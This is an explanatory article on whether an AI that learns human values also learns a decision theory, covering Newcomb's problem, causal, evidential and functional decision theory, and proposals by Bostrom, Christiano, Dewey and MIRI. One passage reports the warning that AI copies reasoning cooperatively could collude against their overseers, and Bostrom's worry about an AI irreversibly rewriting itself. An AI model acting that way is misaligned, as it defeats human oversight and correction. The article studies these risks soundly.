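# Value learning and decision theory: whether an AI that learns human values also learns how to choose

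## What value learning and decision theory each contribute to a choice

Value learning is an approach to AI in which a system infers what people care about from evidence such as their behaviour, statements or feedback, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers wrote down. Decision theory is the study of which act is rational for an agent with given beliefs and values. A system that has learned what people value still has to choose something, and decision theorists disagree about how beliefs and values should combine into a choice. Some AI safety researchers proposed that designers need not settle this disagreement in advance, since a system that learns human values could also work out which decision theory people would endorse. How far this proposal can succeed depends on what values contribute to a choice and what has to come from elsewhere.

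### The parts of a choice

Decision theorists describe a choice with three ingredients. Credences are the agent's degrees of belief, which ideally obey the laws of probability. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent values them. The remaining ingredient, a rule of supposition, is easier to overlook. An agent who is still deliberating has not yet acted, so to evaluate an act she must suppose that she performs it and ask how probable each outcome is under that supposition. The expected utility of an act a is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, weighted by those probabilities:

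EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The utility function supplies U, and the credences are the starting point for P. The word "if" stands for the rule of supposition, which differs between the main decision theories. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) quote the philosopher James Joyce, who held that the theories differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and are not competing accounts of value.

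In most everyday choices, both readings of "if" lead to the same decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that he is more likely to pass if he studies. Studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one, so his reasoning fails on either reading. The readings differ when one event is evidence of another but does not cause it. For example, a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads is more likely to land heads again, though the first toss does not affect the second.

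### What a value learner learns

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave an early definition of a value learner. He worried that reinforcement learning builds agents to maximise a reward signal, which is not what people want from them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* describes his alternative, in which the designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each one that changes with the agent's history of actions and observations. The agent then averages utility across the pool, weighting each function by its probability. Suppose a household assistant gives 80% probability to a utility function on which its owner values a quiet afternoon at 10 and a clean floor at 4, and 20% to one with the numbers swapped. Quiet averages 8.8 and the clean floor 5.2, so the assistant puts off vacuuming unless the owner's complaints about dust shift the probabilities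 enough. The designer still has to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function and instruct the agent to maximise it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known technical method related to this idea. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to states of an environment. They began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy, meaning a rule from situations to actions, would be optimal. More than one reward function always fits, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the task similarly, as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

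Other researchers consider different kinds of evidence or different goals for value learning. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares examines learning from labelled training data. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah uses "ambitious" only for learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. An AI that maximises the right utility function more capably than people do could achieve more of what they care about than they can, whereas an AI that only imitates them can at best match them.

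Value learning therefore normally outputs a utility function, a reward function, or a probability distribution over such functions, but not a rule of supposition. Shah says he assumes by fiat that the AI maximises expected utility, but calculating expected utility requires a way of assigning probabilities to outcomes, supposing the AI takes a given action. Designers can leave this method unspecified only as long as every candidate method gives the same answer.

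### Newcomb's problem

The standard case where the candidate theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Whichever act an agent chooses, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

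| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let utility equal dollars. Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent treats the supposed act as a piece of news, updates her beliefs on it, and picks the act with the highest value of

E[U | a]

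where E stands for expected value and the bar for "given". One-boxing is good evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

An evidential decision theorist of this kind takes one box. With these payoffs, she expects more from taking one box than from taking both whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

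Causal decision theory (CDT) reads "if" as an intervention, and the agent picks the act with the highest value of

E[U | do(a)]

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Draw a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, set the act to a by hand, delete every arrow that leads into the act, and recompute only what lies downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem the agent's predisposition influences both her act and the forecast. Once the arrow from predisposition to act is gone, the supposed act carries no information about the forecast. Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box holds the million, which is now the same for both acts:

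- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, and equally so whether the opaque box is full or empty.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how an agent could in principle estimate each quantity. She could estimate the evidential one by watching similar agents face the boxes and recording what each type of chooser took home. The causal one would require a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the choices in a way the predictor could not foresee. Among the agents she watched, most one-boxers would be millionaires. In the trial, full boxes would turn up equally often in both groups, so the two-boxers would take home $1,000 more on average.

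Advocates of one-boxing point out that one-boxers get rich, and ask why two-boxers do not if they are so rational. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and they offer a parallel imaginary case, the smoking lesion, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The simple form of EDT favours abstaining because it is evidence of not having the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the relevant evidence, so her act adds none. But by the same reasoning EDT would favour two-boxing, so his defence undermines the EDT case for one-boxing. It also relies on a degree of self-knowledge that not every agent has.

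In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist and someone who takes only one box can share every credence about the set-up and every utility, and still choose differently. Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that even a causal decision theorist who has just asked for both boxes should expect to receive only $1,000.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

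EDT and CDT both evaluate a single act given what the agent has observed so far. Updateless decision theory, which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent follow the policy that looked best before she made her observations. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a formal version, in which the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, finds the best one, f*, and returns f*(X) on receiving input X.

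Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. For each possible output, the agent considers what would happen if the function returned it everywhere the function is computed, including in an accurate predictor's model of her. She then picks the output with the best results.

A variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent shows what changes when an agent chooses policies instead of acts. The predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Once an agent sees the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate expected winnings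 of $11,000 for such agents and $990,010 for an agent who had bound herself in advance to take only the second box on seeing the million. An updateless agent acts as if she had made that commitment.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that agents who win more are therefore more rational. He argues that for an agent who sees both sums, taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more, and that this is best for her now even though one-boxers usually find a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how she reasons, so anyone can collect the million by predictably leaving the $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an act by its payoff in the situation at hand or by how agents who act that way generally fare, and an appeal to either measure assumes much of what the other side denies.

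All of these theories also have technical gaps. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein object to EDT that a deterministic AI with an accurate description of itself would give probability zero to every act it is not going to take, and conditional probabilities given an event of probability zero are undefined. Updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). Functional decision theory needs a map of how changing a function's output would affect everything else, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive one from observation and experiment. CDT has less of a problem here, since Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from data.

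### Software that can be copied and predicted

Humans rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or a reliable predictor of their choices. Software is more likely to, because other parties can copy or inspect its source code or, for a neural network, its weights. Oesterheld notes that successful software normally exists in many copies. He also thinks the differences between decision theories probably don't matter in most situations, so their practical importance depends on how often AI systems will deal with their own copies or with parties that can predict their choices.

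The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the payoffs of Newcomb's problem: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector whose partner gets nothing. Neither copy can influence the other, so under CDT each defects and goes home with $1,000. Under EDT each takes its own cooperation as evidence of the other's, and both end up with the million. MacDermott and colleagues work out what each theory favours in all three problems, including updateless versions of EDT and CDT:

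| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Cooperation between copies can be bad for the people who deploy them. Several safety proposals would have AI systems expose one another's misconduct. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems whose reasoning leads them to cooperate in such a dilemma could also collude against their overseers, the people or systems that score what an AI does. Two systems with the same learned utility function could therefore behave quite differently under supervision because they reason differently about their copies.

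### Standards and procedures

A philosopher may treat each formula as a standard that separates right acts from wrong ones, while an engineer may treat it as a procedure that an agent runs to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares read their equations both ways, as constraints on rational choice and as algorithms that a programmer could put into a machine. A shopper who takes the cheaper of two identical loaves out of habit meets the standards of both CDT and EDT without running either procedure.

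A standard for choosing can favour a procedure that violates it. In Newcomb's problem, if a causal decision theorist could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, she should do so by the standard of CDT, because binding herself would cause a better forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational at the time of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, since they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. Whether or not they are right, finding the correct standard would not by itself settle what a designer should build. Oesterheld likewise allows that people who had identified the right decision theory for themselves might still want an AI to run a different one.

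### Three questions about learned values

The question of whether learned values determine an AI's decision procedure contains at least three questions, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether values settle which decision procedure is correct is a philosophical question. In Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential decision theorists agree on the worth of every outcome but disagree about which boxes to take. This suggests that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the correct procedure. A defender of the opposite view could reply that people value ways of choosing as well as outcomes.

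A learner may not be able to infer a person's decision procedure from the same behaviour it uses to infer their values. Decision theories agree in ordinary choices, so a record of those choices may fit several theories. A method that assumes people behave optimally also assumes something about how they choose before it sees any data. Whether a learner can distinguish values from decision procedure by watching behaviour therefore depends partly on its starting assumptions.

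An AI may represent a decision procedure accurately and explain it on request, but choose its actions by a different process. To find out whether training an AI for values has made it use the procedure, its designers would have to examine what the training rewarded and how the system chooses. They could not learn this from a correct description of human values.

Even if one-boxing did follow from what people care about, an AI that learns human values might not learn to one-box. An AI trained on shopping records might never discover the connection, because shoppers seldom face predictors. Another AI might discover it and explain the argument well, but still take both boxes, because its training rewarded good explanations without changing how it makes choices.

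## The proposal to let an AI work out the decision theory people would endorse

Designers who do not know which decision theory is correct could leave the question to the AI, specifying only that its answer must match what people would endorse if they thought about it for long enough. The AI could look for that theory and adopt it, or it could predict people's verdicts on its actions without settling on any theory. Designers could also train it to reason as people do when they are unsure. In each version, the AI has to act before it knows what people would eventually conclude.

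### An AI that searches for its own decision theory

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argues for leaving the choice of values to an AI, then considers doing the same with decision theory. He points out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and designers who gave a powerful AI their own favourite theory could lock in a serious mistake. He prefers indirect normativity, in which designers state a condition that the right standard must satisfy and the AI works out which standard satisfies it. His main example is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A superintelligent AI would probably have more accurate beliefs than people on most topics, so he hopes it could estimate more accurately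 than they can what they would conclude.

Bostrom lists an AI's decision theory separately from its goals, its epistemology (how it forms beliefs) and whether humans review its plans, though in a note he leaves open whether an AI has to divide neatly into such components. The decision theory might determine, for instance, whether an AI gives in to extortion or how it treats tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. He is somewhat more hopeful about writing down the right decision theory than the right values. But researchers had only recently discovered many of the problems with the leading theories, so he suspects there are others nobody has noticed. He thinks a flawed theory could lead to an existential catastrophe.

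He therefore considers having the AI use the decision theory, D, that people would want it to use if they had thought long and hard about it. The AI cannot start with D, because it does not yet know what D is. Finding out involves choices, such as which experiments to run, how much computing power to acquire and when to stop looking. The AI needs an interim theory, D′, to make these choices.

One candidate for D′ is a mixture of the AI's current hypotheses about D, weighted by their probabilities, though Bostrom says that nobody has solved the technical problems of doing this in general. He also worries that the AI could do something irreversible during the search, such as rewriting itself to run on a bad theory. His alternative is "restricted rationality", a deliberately simple and dependable rule that the AI would follow until certain conditions were met and it could switch to a better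 theory. The rule would ignore exotic considerations, even some that may turn out to be legitimate. In Newcomb's problem, an AI that ignored predictors would take both boxes. If D later turned out to be EDT, the AI would have given up $799,000 in expectation by EDT's standard. The designers might accept such a loss in return for predictable behaviour, but they would still have to specify when the AI should switch theories. Bostrom calls it an open research question whether this could work.

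The same indirect approach looks safer for epistemology than for decision theory. Two AIs that start with moderately different prior probabilities will usually come to agree once they have seen enough evidence. Evidence does not settle the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists, who can agree on all the facts of Newcomb's problem and still choose differently. Bostrom thinks the risk of irrecoverable error is larger for decision theory, partly because an AI with a sufficiently wrong theory may see no reason to switch.

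He does mention one way indirectly specified values could help. If people's idealised selves knew that the AI used a faulty decision theory, they could give it values that cancelled out the fault. For example, they could make an AI that uses causal decision theory take one box in Newcomb's problem by having it value leaving the clear box behind at $1,001, a dollar more than the box contains. This kind of correction works only if the idealised selves foresee where the faulty theory will go wrong.

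### Judging actions instead of worlds

In Paul Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, the AI doesn't have to identify a decision theory at all. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, begins by defining his preferences over possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could turn out:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

He would like a powerful AI to take the action a that makes E[U(w) | do(a)] as large as possible. But this expression has no definite meaning until someone supplies a probability distribution over worlds and an interpretation of "do(a)". (He uses the notation as a placeholder and does not commit himself to Pearl's definition.) So he defines a second function, which applies to actions:

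U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI now takes the action with the highest E[U′(a)]. In Newcomb's problem, U values the four possible results, while U′ assigns one value to taking only the opaque box and another to taking both. Both values already reflect whatever a person would conclude about causes, evidence and predictors. If the AI is uncertain about these values, it averages over the possibilities.

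Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat but argues that it is not one. He distinguishes an algorithmic problem from a philosophical hazard. An AI that cannot work out the likely results of its actions will achieve little under either definition, and replacing U with U′ does not help with that. The philosophical hazard is that designers commit the AI to one definition of E[U(w) | do(a)] before they know which is right. For example, a programmer who wrote Pearl's definition into an AI's top-level rule would have settled Newcomb's problem in favour of two-boxing, even if she had never heard of it. With U′, she can put off the decision until the idealised reflection.

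He also argues that U′ is no harder to define than U and may be easier. Possible worlds are so vast and complicated that people might have to think about one for long enough to become very different from who they are today, whereas actions are more familiar. A program able to estimate E[U(w) | do(a)], however that is defined, could probably estimate E[U′(a)] just as well.

The reflecting person has to understand an action's consequences to judge it well, but Christiano argues that U′ only needs to be as wise as the AI itself. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to recommend a drug that will harm patients in twenty years, and the AI cannot foresee the harm. A wiser judge would object to the drug, but the AI could not predict the objection, so the judge's extra wisdom would not change the recommendation. A judge less wise than the AI would be a bigger problem, because the AI might foresee the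 harm and also predict that the judge would miss it. The standard of reflection therefore has to rise with the AI's abilities. Christiano expects this to be manageable, because a process that can work out the consequences of today's actions seems much easier to find than one people would trust with the entire future.

At the end of the post, Christiano concedes that a superintelligent AI probably would not calculate a value for every possible action and take the best. It would have to decide what to think about and for how long, and it might consist of many components and rules of thumb whose combined behaviour only looks like the pursuit of a goal. Maximising E[U(w)] might be a particularly useful principle for organising such a system, and he doesn't know whether maximising E[U′(a)] could replace it. He regards this as the best reason to study decision theory today, though he thinks the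 case is weaker and subtler than people often assume. He is still not convinced that designers must work out decision theory themselves rather than leave it to the AI.

### Learning to reason from people

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) drew partly on Christiano's writing to argue for training an AI's reasoning directly. Dewey had defined the value learner six years earlier, and by 2017 he led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder. He was assessing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that hoped to develop a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason, including a decision theory.

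In the most common machine learning methods, a system learns to approximate a function, such as a policy that earns a high reward, and its way of making decisions is a by-product. Dewey wanted designers to train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. It would learn the parts of decision theory that researchers can formalise, as well as the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people rely on when they are unsure which theory is correct. For example, someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem might ask how the predictor built up its record, or phone a friend, before choosing. Dewey also wanted systems to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, and then to act conservatively and consult people more.

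Dewey agreed with MIRI that causal decision theory is an unsatisfying account of how an AI should decide, and he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy. But he doubted that the wider programme would make AI safer. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it matured while other alignment research made little progress, and about 10% once he allowed for other research. He tentatively put the probability that the formal work would be applicable to advanced AI systems at 25%, and the probability that other research was more promising, especially learning to reason from humans, at 75%. These are one funder's estimates from 2017, and he thought it very likely that parts of his assessment would prove mistaken or miscalibrated.

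He also had doubts about his preferred approach, because researchers had done very little work on it and learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more capable than people. In the comments under Dewey's post, one reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano partly agreed, but replied that his proposals were easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing code for them, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems.

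Newcomb's problem shows a limit to relying on people's approval of individual steps. Many people find every step of the argument for one-boxing reasonable, and many find the same for two-boxing. A system that had learned to produce only steps people approve of could construct either argument, but would still need a way to tell which conclusion they would keep after comparing the two.

### Acting before the verdict is known

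An AI that maximises E[U′(a)] can act while it is unsure what people would conclude. Take Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs and the same 90% accurate predictor as before. Let w be the AI's credence that reflection would lead people to value the two acts as EDT does, and 1 − w its credence that they would value them as CDT does. Assume that the reflecting people know no more than the AI about what is in the opaque box. On EDT's valuation, taking one box is better by $799,000. On CDT's, taking both is better by $1,000. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected U′ when

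799,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

which is to say when w is above 0.00125, or one in 800. An AI that is 99% confident that people would side with CDT still takes one box, because 0.01 × $799,000 is $7,990, while 0.99 × $1,000 is only $990.

The same AI has a reason to find out more before it chooses. If it could learn people's verdict in advance without affecting the forecast, there is a 99% chance that it would switch to taking both boxes and gain $1,000 by the standard people endorse, so the information is worth up to $990. An AI that was certain of either theory would pay nothing for it. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, makes a similar point with a story about a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5 to read. Someone facing a Newcomb-like choice over doses of a life-saving drug would be reckless not to buy it. Yet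 EDT ranks buying the book and then one-boxing below one-boxing straight away, and CDT ranks buying it and then two-boxing below two-boxing straight away. Buying the book makes sense only by a standard that accounts for the reader's uncertainty between the theories.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, had already proposed that decision theory should take such uncertainty into account. His rule, meta decision theory, works like the calculation above. It weights an option's value under each decision theory by one's credence in that theory, then adds up the results. Two cases in *The Evidentialist's Wager* suggest that people already think somewhat like this. In both, a predictor who is almost never wrong fills an opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would take just that box.

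- The opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking only the opaque box seems right, since under CDT the extra box is worth only a stick of gum.
- The opaque box may hold a million doses and a stick of gum, and the transparent box holds another million doses. Taking both seems right, since under EDT only the gum is at stake.

EDT favours one box in both cases and CDT favours two boxes in both, so neither theory alone explains why the intuitive answer changes. A rule that compares how much is at stake under each theory does explain it.

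### Whether the two theories' stakes are comparable

This calculation subtracts CDT's $1,000 from EDT's $799,000 as though both theories measured value in the same unit. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Someone torn between a theory that requires maximising welfare and one that forbids using people as means has no obvious way to decide how many lives matter as much as one violation of that prohibition. If the theories have no common scale, the threshold of one in 800 is meaningless.

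MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT differ only over which probabilities to use, so they can share one value function. If a moral theory supplies the values of outcomes, it supplies the same values to both. If the values have to come from the agent's own preferences, MacAskill and colleagues rely on a theorem by James Joyce that covers both decision theories. Evidential and causal supposition agree when the agent supposes something trivially true, so her preferences under that supposition can fix a single scale for both.

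A critic could object that this choice of scale is biased towards EDT, just as some methods of comparing ethical theories always let total welfare outweigh average welfare. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example in which the same scale gives CDT the higher stakes. Someone raising money for charity can take only a box that a 99% accurate predictor may have filled with $20,000, or take it and a second box containing $10,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and always chooses as she does, and each dollar he wins cancels out the good done by one of hers. For CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000 whatever the twin does. For EDT, taking one box would normally be better by $9,600, but it is also evidence that the twin gains $4,800 more, which halves the advantage to $4,800.

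Their answer works for someone who is unsure whether to use EDT or CDT with values she already has. An AI estimating U′ instead has to predict how good people would judge an action to be, and they might not express that judgement in expected dollars. After long reflection, they might regard one act as rational and the other as a mistake. If under each theory the endorsed act scored 1 and the other 0, the AI would take one box only when w was above one half. Christiano's definition does not specify a scale, so designers would have to include one in the description of the reflection or leave the AI to guess which scale people would choose.

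A shared scale also favours EDT for altruists, in a way that people might not like. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist's choice is probably correlated with the choices of many similar agents elsewhere in a large universe. Each of those agents raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. If 999 others faced Newcomb's boxes and always chose as the AI did, and the AI cared about everyone's winnings, the confidence in EDT it would need to take one box would fall from one in 800 to about one in 800,000. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists who are unsure should typically act as EDT recommends, even if they have considerably more confidence in CDT. They leave open whether one should hedge between decision theories at all. An AI that hedged in this way could spend its whole search for D following a theory that people would almost certainly reject.

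### MIRI's case against delegation

Soares and Fallenstein, two MIRI researchers, address the indirect approach in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They consider building a system that makes good enough decisions, restricting it to areas where people trust those decisions, and letting it develop a better decision theory by working out how humans would have wanted it to decide. They reply that "modern knowledge is not sufficient even for an indirect approach". They think designers need to understand the obstacles well enough to be confident that the system would carry out the indirect procedure correctly, but do not necessarily need a finished decision theory.

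They support this argument with an analogy from probability theory. Designers who understand ideal Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how to revise beliefs in light of evidence, could ask a capable AI to find better and better approximations to it. Before probability theory existed, designers could only have asked for good ways to change one's mind, with little idea whether the AI was answering the question they meant. The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), contrasts this case with computer vision. Most capable AI systems would have an incentive to improve their own vision, and a good automated engineer could contribute to the field even if its own vision was poor.

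Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate the sort of understanding they have in mind. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine traces every possible continuation of the game and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from Shannon's description what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description of ideal decision-making before anyone relies on shortcuts in a superintelligent AI.

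Soares and Fallenstein also deny that progress in AI will automatically supply this understanding. They think causal reasoning may be unsatisfactory as a decision theory but still good enough for someone to build a smarter-than-human system with it. Developers would notice poor machine vision because the product would fail, but they might never notice a flaw that appears only when the system deals with copies of itself.

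Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later explained in *Comment on decision theory* why the institute studied the subject. He argued that puzzles about counterfactuals, updateless choice and coordination revealed gaps in the best available understanding of good reasoning. He expected developers who lacked that understanding to have more trouble designing, inspecting and repairing an advanced AI. The aim was not to make sure that AI systems are "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve". On this view, MIRI's research would be useful even if Christiano was right that nobody needs to install a decision theory, because people have to understand the systems they build.

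Soares made a similar case in the comments under Dewey's post, comparing an early mistake in AI design to one made by the designers of the programming language C. In the early 1970s, they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs have had security holes as a result ever since. But he thought a serious flaw in an AI's design was more likely to stop the system from working, or to misalign it in ways its developers could easily see, than to cause a catastrophe.

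Whether the probability analogy supports MIRI's conclusion depends on what the designers would be delegating. "Find a good decision theory" is a vague request, because philosophers disagree about how to judge decision theories. Christiano asks for something narrower, a prediction of what certain people would conclude under certain conditions. Designers could ask an AI for that prediction without knowing the answer, just as a company can commission an opinion poll. They would still have to specify the conditions, and a small change in how the reflection works could change the conclusion. They would also have no independent way to check the result, since the idealised reflection never takes place. Christiano's proposal therefore answers the complaint that the task is unclear, but it gives designers little of the confidence that Soares and Fallenstein want them to have before relying on it.

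### Whether delegation needs a decision theory to begin with

An AI that searches for a decision theory has to make choices during the search, so it needs a rule for choosing before it has found one. If the designers ask it to find that rule as well, it needs another rule to guide that search. MacAskill and colleagues face the same regress. An agent who is unsure between EDT and CDT needs a second-order theory about how to act on that uncertainty. She should presumably be unsure about second-order theories too, so she needs a third-order theory, and so on. They describe this as a major challenge to their argument and assume in the paper that it has a solution.

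The choice of second-order theory can decide what an AI does. One rival to averaging is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most probable. The AI that is 99% confident that people would side with CDT takes one box if it averages and both boxes if it follows its favourite. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that in ethics this rule sometimes leads an agent through a series of choices that are worse, according to every moral theory she takes seriously, than the opposite choices. He finds the same fault in several other rules that avoid comparing values across theories. If his argument carries over to decision theories, it counts against My Favourite Theory, but it does not show that averaging is correct.

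Christiano's formula stops the regress by stipulation. The AI maximises the expectation of U′, and the formula doesn't direct it to ask whether maximising expectations is the right response to uncertainty. The formula also needs no rule for supposing an act at the top level, because the AI only has to estimate a verdict, as a lawyer can estimate how a court would rule on an unsigned contract. This deals with the part of the regress that concerns Newcomb's problem, because EDT and CDT disagree about how to suppose an act.

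The formula still contains assumptions about how to choose. Averaging implies an attitude to risk. An AI that gave no credence to people endorsing an updateless theory would leave such theories out of its estimates, however strong the case for them. A version of the supposition problem could also return. An AI that knew it was usually right about people's verdicts might treat its own inclination to take both boxes as evidence that they would approve. If it then conditioned on its choice when estimating U′, it would be using evidential reasoning that nobody had decided to give it. Christiano's "final wrinkle" concerns the AI's choices about its own thinking, such as when to stop predicting the verdict and act. The AI could apply U′ to these as well, but predicting people's verdict on each one takes further thought, so at some point it has to follow a rule without checking it.

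Delegation is still possible. People act every day without a justified theory of how to act when they are unsure which decision theory is right, and Christiano expects an AI to behave sensibly in the meantime, just as he would. A program can run an averaging rule whether or not anyone has justified it. The regress objection is therefore wrong if it means that an AI cannot begin without the correct decision theory. It does show that designers who delegate the choice of decision theory still choose a starting procedure themselves, deliberately or by accident. A crude procedure may be good enough if it only has to handle ordinary research decisions until the AI has a good idea of what people would endorse. But developers would probably run many copies of the AI to speed up the search, and those copies would have to decide whether to cooperate with one another before any of them had found the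 answer.

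## Whether a utility function already contains a rule for choosing

An AI that learned a rule for choosing while learning what people value would not need a starting procedure from its designers. The usual reason to doubt that it would learn such a rule is that utilities describe how good outcomes are and leave open how to act on them. But people also care about how they act, how much risk they run and perhaps even what happens in worlds that never come about. If those concerns are part of their values, a utility function that included them might also contain part of a decision theory.

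### The separation argument

Newcomb's problem supplies a short argument that utilities and rules for choosing are separate:

1. A utility function ranks outcomes, which in Newcomb's problem are the four possible sums of money.
2. A causal and an evidential decision theorist can assign the same utility to each sum and share all their credences about the set-up, including how often the predictor is right.
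3. The causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and the evidential one takes only the opaque box.
4. If utilities and credences together determined the choice, two agents who shared them would choose alike.

It follows that utilities over outcomes do not fix the rule, even in combination with credences.

Critics of this conclusion do better to challenge the first or second premise, because the third only describes what the two theories recommend and the fourth defines "determined". The first depends on what counts as an outcome. The second requires that we can identify someone's utilities without already knowing how she chooses. This seems safe to assume for CDT and EDT, because both recommend the same bets on an ordinary coin. An experimenter could therefore use coin bets to measure both people's utilities before showing them the boxes.

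### A bonus for leaving the clear box

Someone might take one box because she values doing so. A causal decision theorist who valued leaving the clear box behind at $1,001 would one-box in the standard problem, as in the correction that Bostrom's idealised people might make. To see how far such a value can replace a decision theory, let the clear box hold s dollars, let b be the bonus the agent attaches to leaving it, and let q be her credence that the opaque box is full. By CDT's reckoning:

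- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + b
- Two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + s

She one-boxes whenever b is greater than s, however good or bad the predictor is. For an evidential decision theorist without a bonus, the predictor's accuracy p is essential:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + s

She one-boxes whenever (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 is greater than s. For the causal decision theorist to match her at every value of s, b must equal (2p − 1) × $1,000,000, so it must change with the predictor's accuracy, p.

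| Predictor's accuracy | Bonus needed to match EDT |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 60% | $200,000 |
| 90% | $800,000 |
| 99% | $980,000 |

The required bonus is the difference between the expected contents of the opaque box given one-boxing and given two-boxing. Calculating it means doing EDT's calculation, so this "value" restates EDT as a utility. The bonus would also have to grow with the prize and apply to a different act in each new problem.

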